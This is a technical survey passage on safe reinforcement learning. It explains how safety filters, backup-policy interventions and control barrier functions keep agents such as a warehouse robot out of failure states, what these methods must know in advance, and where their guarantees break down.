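Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, requires complete information about the current state, and relies on perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it wouldn't have to learn everything by asking. Liaw and Plaut add that providing a human supervisor for every AI system may become impractical as more are deployed, which is why they studied abstention.

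### How a safety filter works

A safety filter can respond much faster than a person. It checks every action the agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to a state where an accident is unavoidable.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives towards a shelf at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. At 80 cm from the shelf, it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a collision. The filter therefore has to intervene earlier. If it checks the robot ten times a second, the robot moves 20 cm between checks. At 1.3 metres from the shelf, the filter lets the robot continue, because it will still be 1.1 metres away at the next check. At 1.1 metres, continuing would leave only 90 cm, so the filter makes the robot brake.

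The states from which the robot can avoid an accident forever form the maximal controlled-invariant set. "Controlled-invariant" means that every state in the set has at least one action that is certain to keep the robot in the set. A filter that uses this set does not need a measure of how much harm a collision would do. The harm could even be infinite, because the filter does not compare it with anything.

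Engineers have several ways to build filters. Predictive filters simulate what would happen after the proposed action. Reachability methods calculate the safe set in advance, and control barrier functions slow the system down as it approaches the edge of a known safe set. Shields, a related technique, use a simplified model with a finite number of states.

### Does a filter reduce performance?

Filters are often thought to make agents less effective. Earlier studies found that an agent unaware of its filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action, so the system oscillates between the agent's choice and the filter's correction. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if that action could take the system out of the maximal safe set, need not make the agent less effective.

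A policy that only ever takes safe actions passes through the filter unchanged and earns the same reward. The filter corrects any other policy into a safe one, so the best reward possible with the filter equals the best reward of any safe policy. The agent can use any ordinary learning algorithm that would find the best policy without a filter, and no accidents happen while it learns. The same filter works for any number of tasks, as long as the environment and the definition of failure stay the same.

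The theorem compares only the final results of learning, not how fast the agent learns. It also requires the filter to be as permissive as possible. A filter that enforced twice the necessary braking distance would still be safe, but it might keep the robot out of narrow aisles that the best safe policy would use. The filter has to stay in place after training, because the agent may have learned to rely on its corrections.

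Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. They ran each method five times per task and compared violations after 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. The agent using it had no violations in any run. The other filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. Its agent had some violations because the estimates were imperfect, but fewer than CPO or a standard algorithm without a filter. Both filters led to final rewards at least as high as the other methods' rewards. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating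 filter also learned fastest, possibly because it wasted less time on manoeuvres that ended at the wall.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The pillars and walls didn't move, a stopped car was always safe, and the filter could simulate the effect of an action before the car took it. The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy, not the earlier reinforcement learning that produced the fallback manoeuvre in a simulator, where accidents were harmless.

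A less demanding approach needs a fallback that is usually safe instead of a perfect filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, an algorithm that compares each proposed action with what a backup policy would do. If the proposed action is too much riskier, the backup policy takes over. The learning algorithm treats this as the end of the episode, with a penalty of 1, so the agent learns to avoid such actions and no longer needs the intervention after training.

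The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. If the learning algorithm comes within ε of the best result on this modified problem, the final policy's failure probability is at most ε higher than the backup policy's. Wagener and colleagues assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe. They also assume that the backup policy is safe from the start with high probability. The agent may also lose reward if the best policy would often trigger the intervention. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1 per cent chance of triggering it can reduce total reward by up to 2 + ε out of a possible 100.

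### Filters need a model

A filter can only be as reliable as its prediction of what an action will do. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It now needs 2 metres to stop, but a filter designed for a dry floor still starts braking only 1.1 metres from the shelf, so the robot hits the shelf at about 1.3 metres per second.

Even with a correct model, the safe set is hard to calculate. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method, dynamic programming, does not scale beyond about six continuous dimensions, whereas the agent in Safety Gymnasium observes more than 40 numbers. They therefore approximated the safe set with a neural network. This approximation has no formal guarantee unless the filter also simulates each action.

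Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much safety a simplified model can lose. Their example is a drone with four propellers. The agent learns in a model where the drone immediately takes whatever tilt the agent commands. On the full system, a separate controller has to bring the drone to that tilt, which takes time. If the policy stays safe in the simple model with probability 1 − δ, then on the full system this probability is at least

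1 − δ − K × (e + b × D) / (1 − a)

Here K measures how strongly an error in the tilt affects the drone's motion, e is the initial error, and D is a limit on the total change in the commands. The controller determines a, the share of the error that remains after each step, and b, the error that a change in the command adds. Suppose δ is 0.01, K is 0.5, a is 0.8 and e + b × D is 0.04. The policy is 99 per cent safe in the simple model, but the theorem guarantees only 89 per cent safety on the full system.

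### Filters need bounded disturbances

A perfect filter accepts an action only if every possible next state lies in the safe set. This requires a limit on outside disturbances such as pushes, gusts of wind or slipping wheels. If pushes follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely unlikely but possible, so in the model some push could knock the robot into the shelf from any state. No state is then certain to be safe, so the safe set is empty. Oh and colleagues assume in their theorem that the set is not empty, and they say that real systems are often designed around "unknown-but-bounded" uncertainty.

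The bound now applies to the size of a push rather than the harm an accident can do. This is often an improvement, because engineers can measure pushes without causing accidents. But they can still set the limit too low. Suppose the pushes are independent and normally distributed, and the engineers set the limit at five standard deviations. With ten checks a second, a push will exceed the limit about once every two days.

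Rabiei and colleagues point out that a system with random noise generally cannot stay safe forever unless the noise is bounded. They therefore guarantee safety only for a limited time and with a chosen probability. Their training problem is a CMDP in which each step outside the safe set has a cost of 1. When the permitted probability of leaving the safe set is tiny, this approach has the same difficulties as counting only catastrophes.

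### Barrier functions under random noise

Control barrier functions were once thought to avoid this problem. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In a common version, the filter lets h shrink by at most its own value per second. Suppose workers stand behind a line on the floor and h is the robot's distance from the line in metres. The robot may then approach at 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but at only 10 cm per second when it is 10 cm away. Without noise, the robot can get ever closer to the line but never reaches it.

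*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended this rule to systems with random noise by applying it to the average rate at which h changes. It included a theorem that a system following the rule stays safe with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed with a simple counterexample that both the theorem and its proof are wrong.

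Suppose the warehouse robot starts 1 metre from the line and approaches as fast as the rule allows, while random vibrations shift it by about 10 cm in a typical second. After five seconds, its average distance from the line is less than 1 cm, but the vibrations typically move it about 7 cm to either side of that average, so there is a 46 per cent chance that it is on the wrong side. If it keeps following the rule in this way, it is certain to cross the line eventually. The rule limits only the robot's average movement, and near the line the vibrations typically shift the robot by more than the remaining distance.

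Another type, the reciprocal barrier function, does keep a system safe with probability 1, as proved by So and colleagues. Its value grows without limit as the system approaches the edge, so the control has to push back ever harder. They also use it to derive a corrected version of the rule for h. But *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that reciprocal barrier functions need unbounded control inputs at the edge. Every real motor has a maximum force, and once the robot needs more than that, the proof no longer applies.

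Other work uses a probability instead. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, propose a barrier function that gives the probability that the system stays in the safe region. A designer can use this probability to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but must again judge how bad an accident would be.

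### What each method must know in advance

The table compares these methods with the mixing rule, which relies on the cost bound.

| Method | What it must know in advance | What limits the harm | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing with a fallback | The cost bound, a fallback policy and a limit on its expected cost | The largest cost of a step | Expected cost within the threshold in every episode, with high probability |
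| Abstaining | How fast rewards can fall, the amount of noise, a familiar situation where committing works, and a harmless way to abstain | The size of the trusted region | Average regret approaches zero |
| Asking a mentor | A class of simple policies that includes the mentor's, and how to recognise unfamiliar situations | The distance to similar situations the mentor has dealt with | Added risk compared with the mentor approaches zero |
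| Perfect safety filter | Which states are failures, and every possible effect of each action | Bounded disturbances | No failures during or after training |
| Backup policy (SAILR) | Which states are unsafe, and a backup policy that is safe from the start | The backup policy's own failure probability | Final policy almost as safe as the backup |
| Reciprocal barrier function | A model of the system's motion and noise | Control forces without a maximum | Safety with probability 1 |
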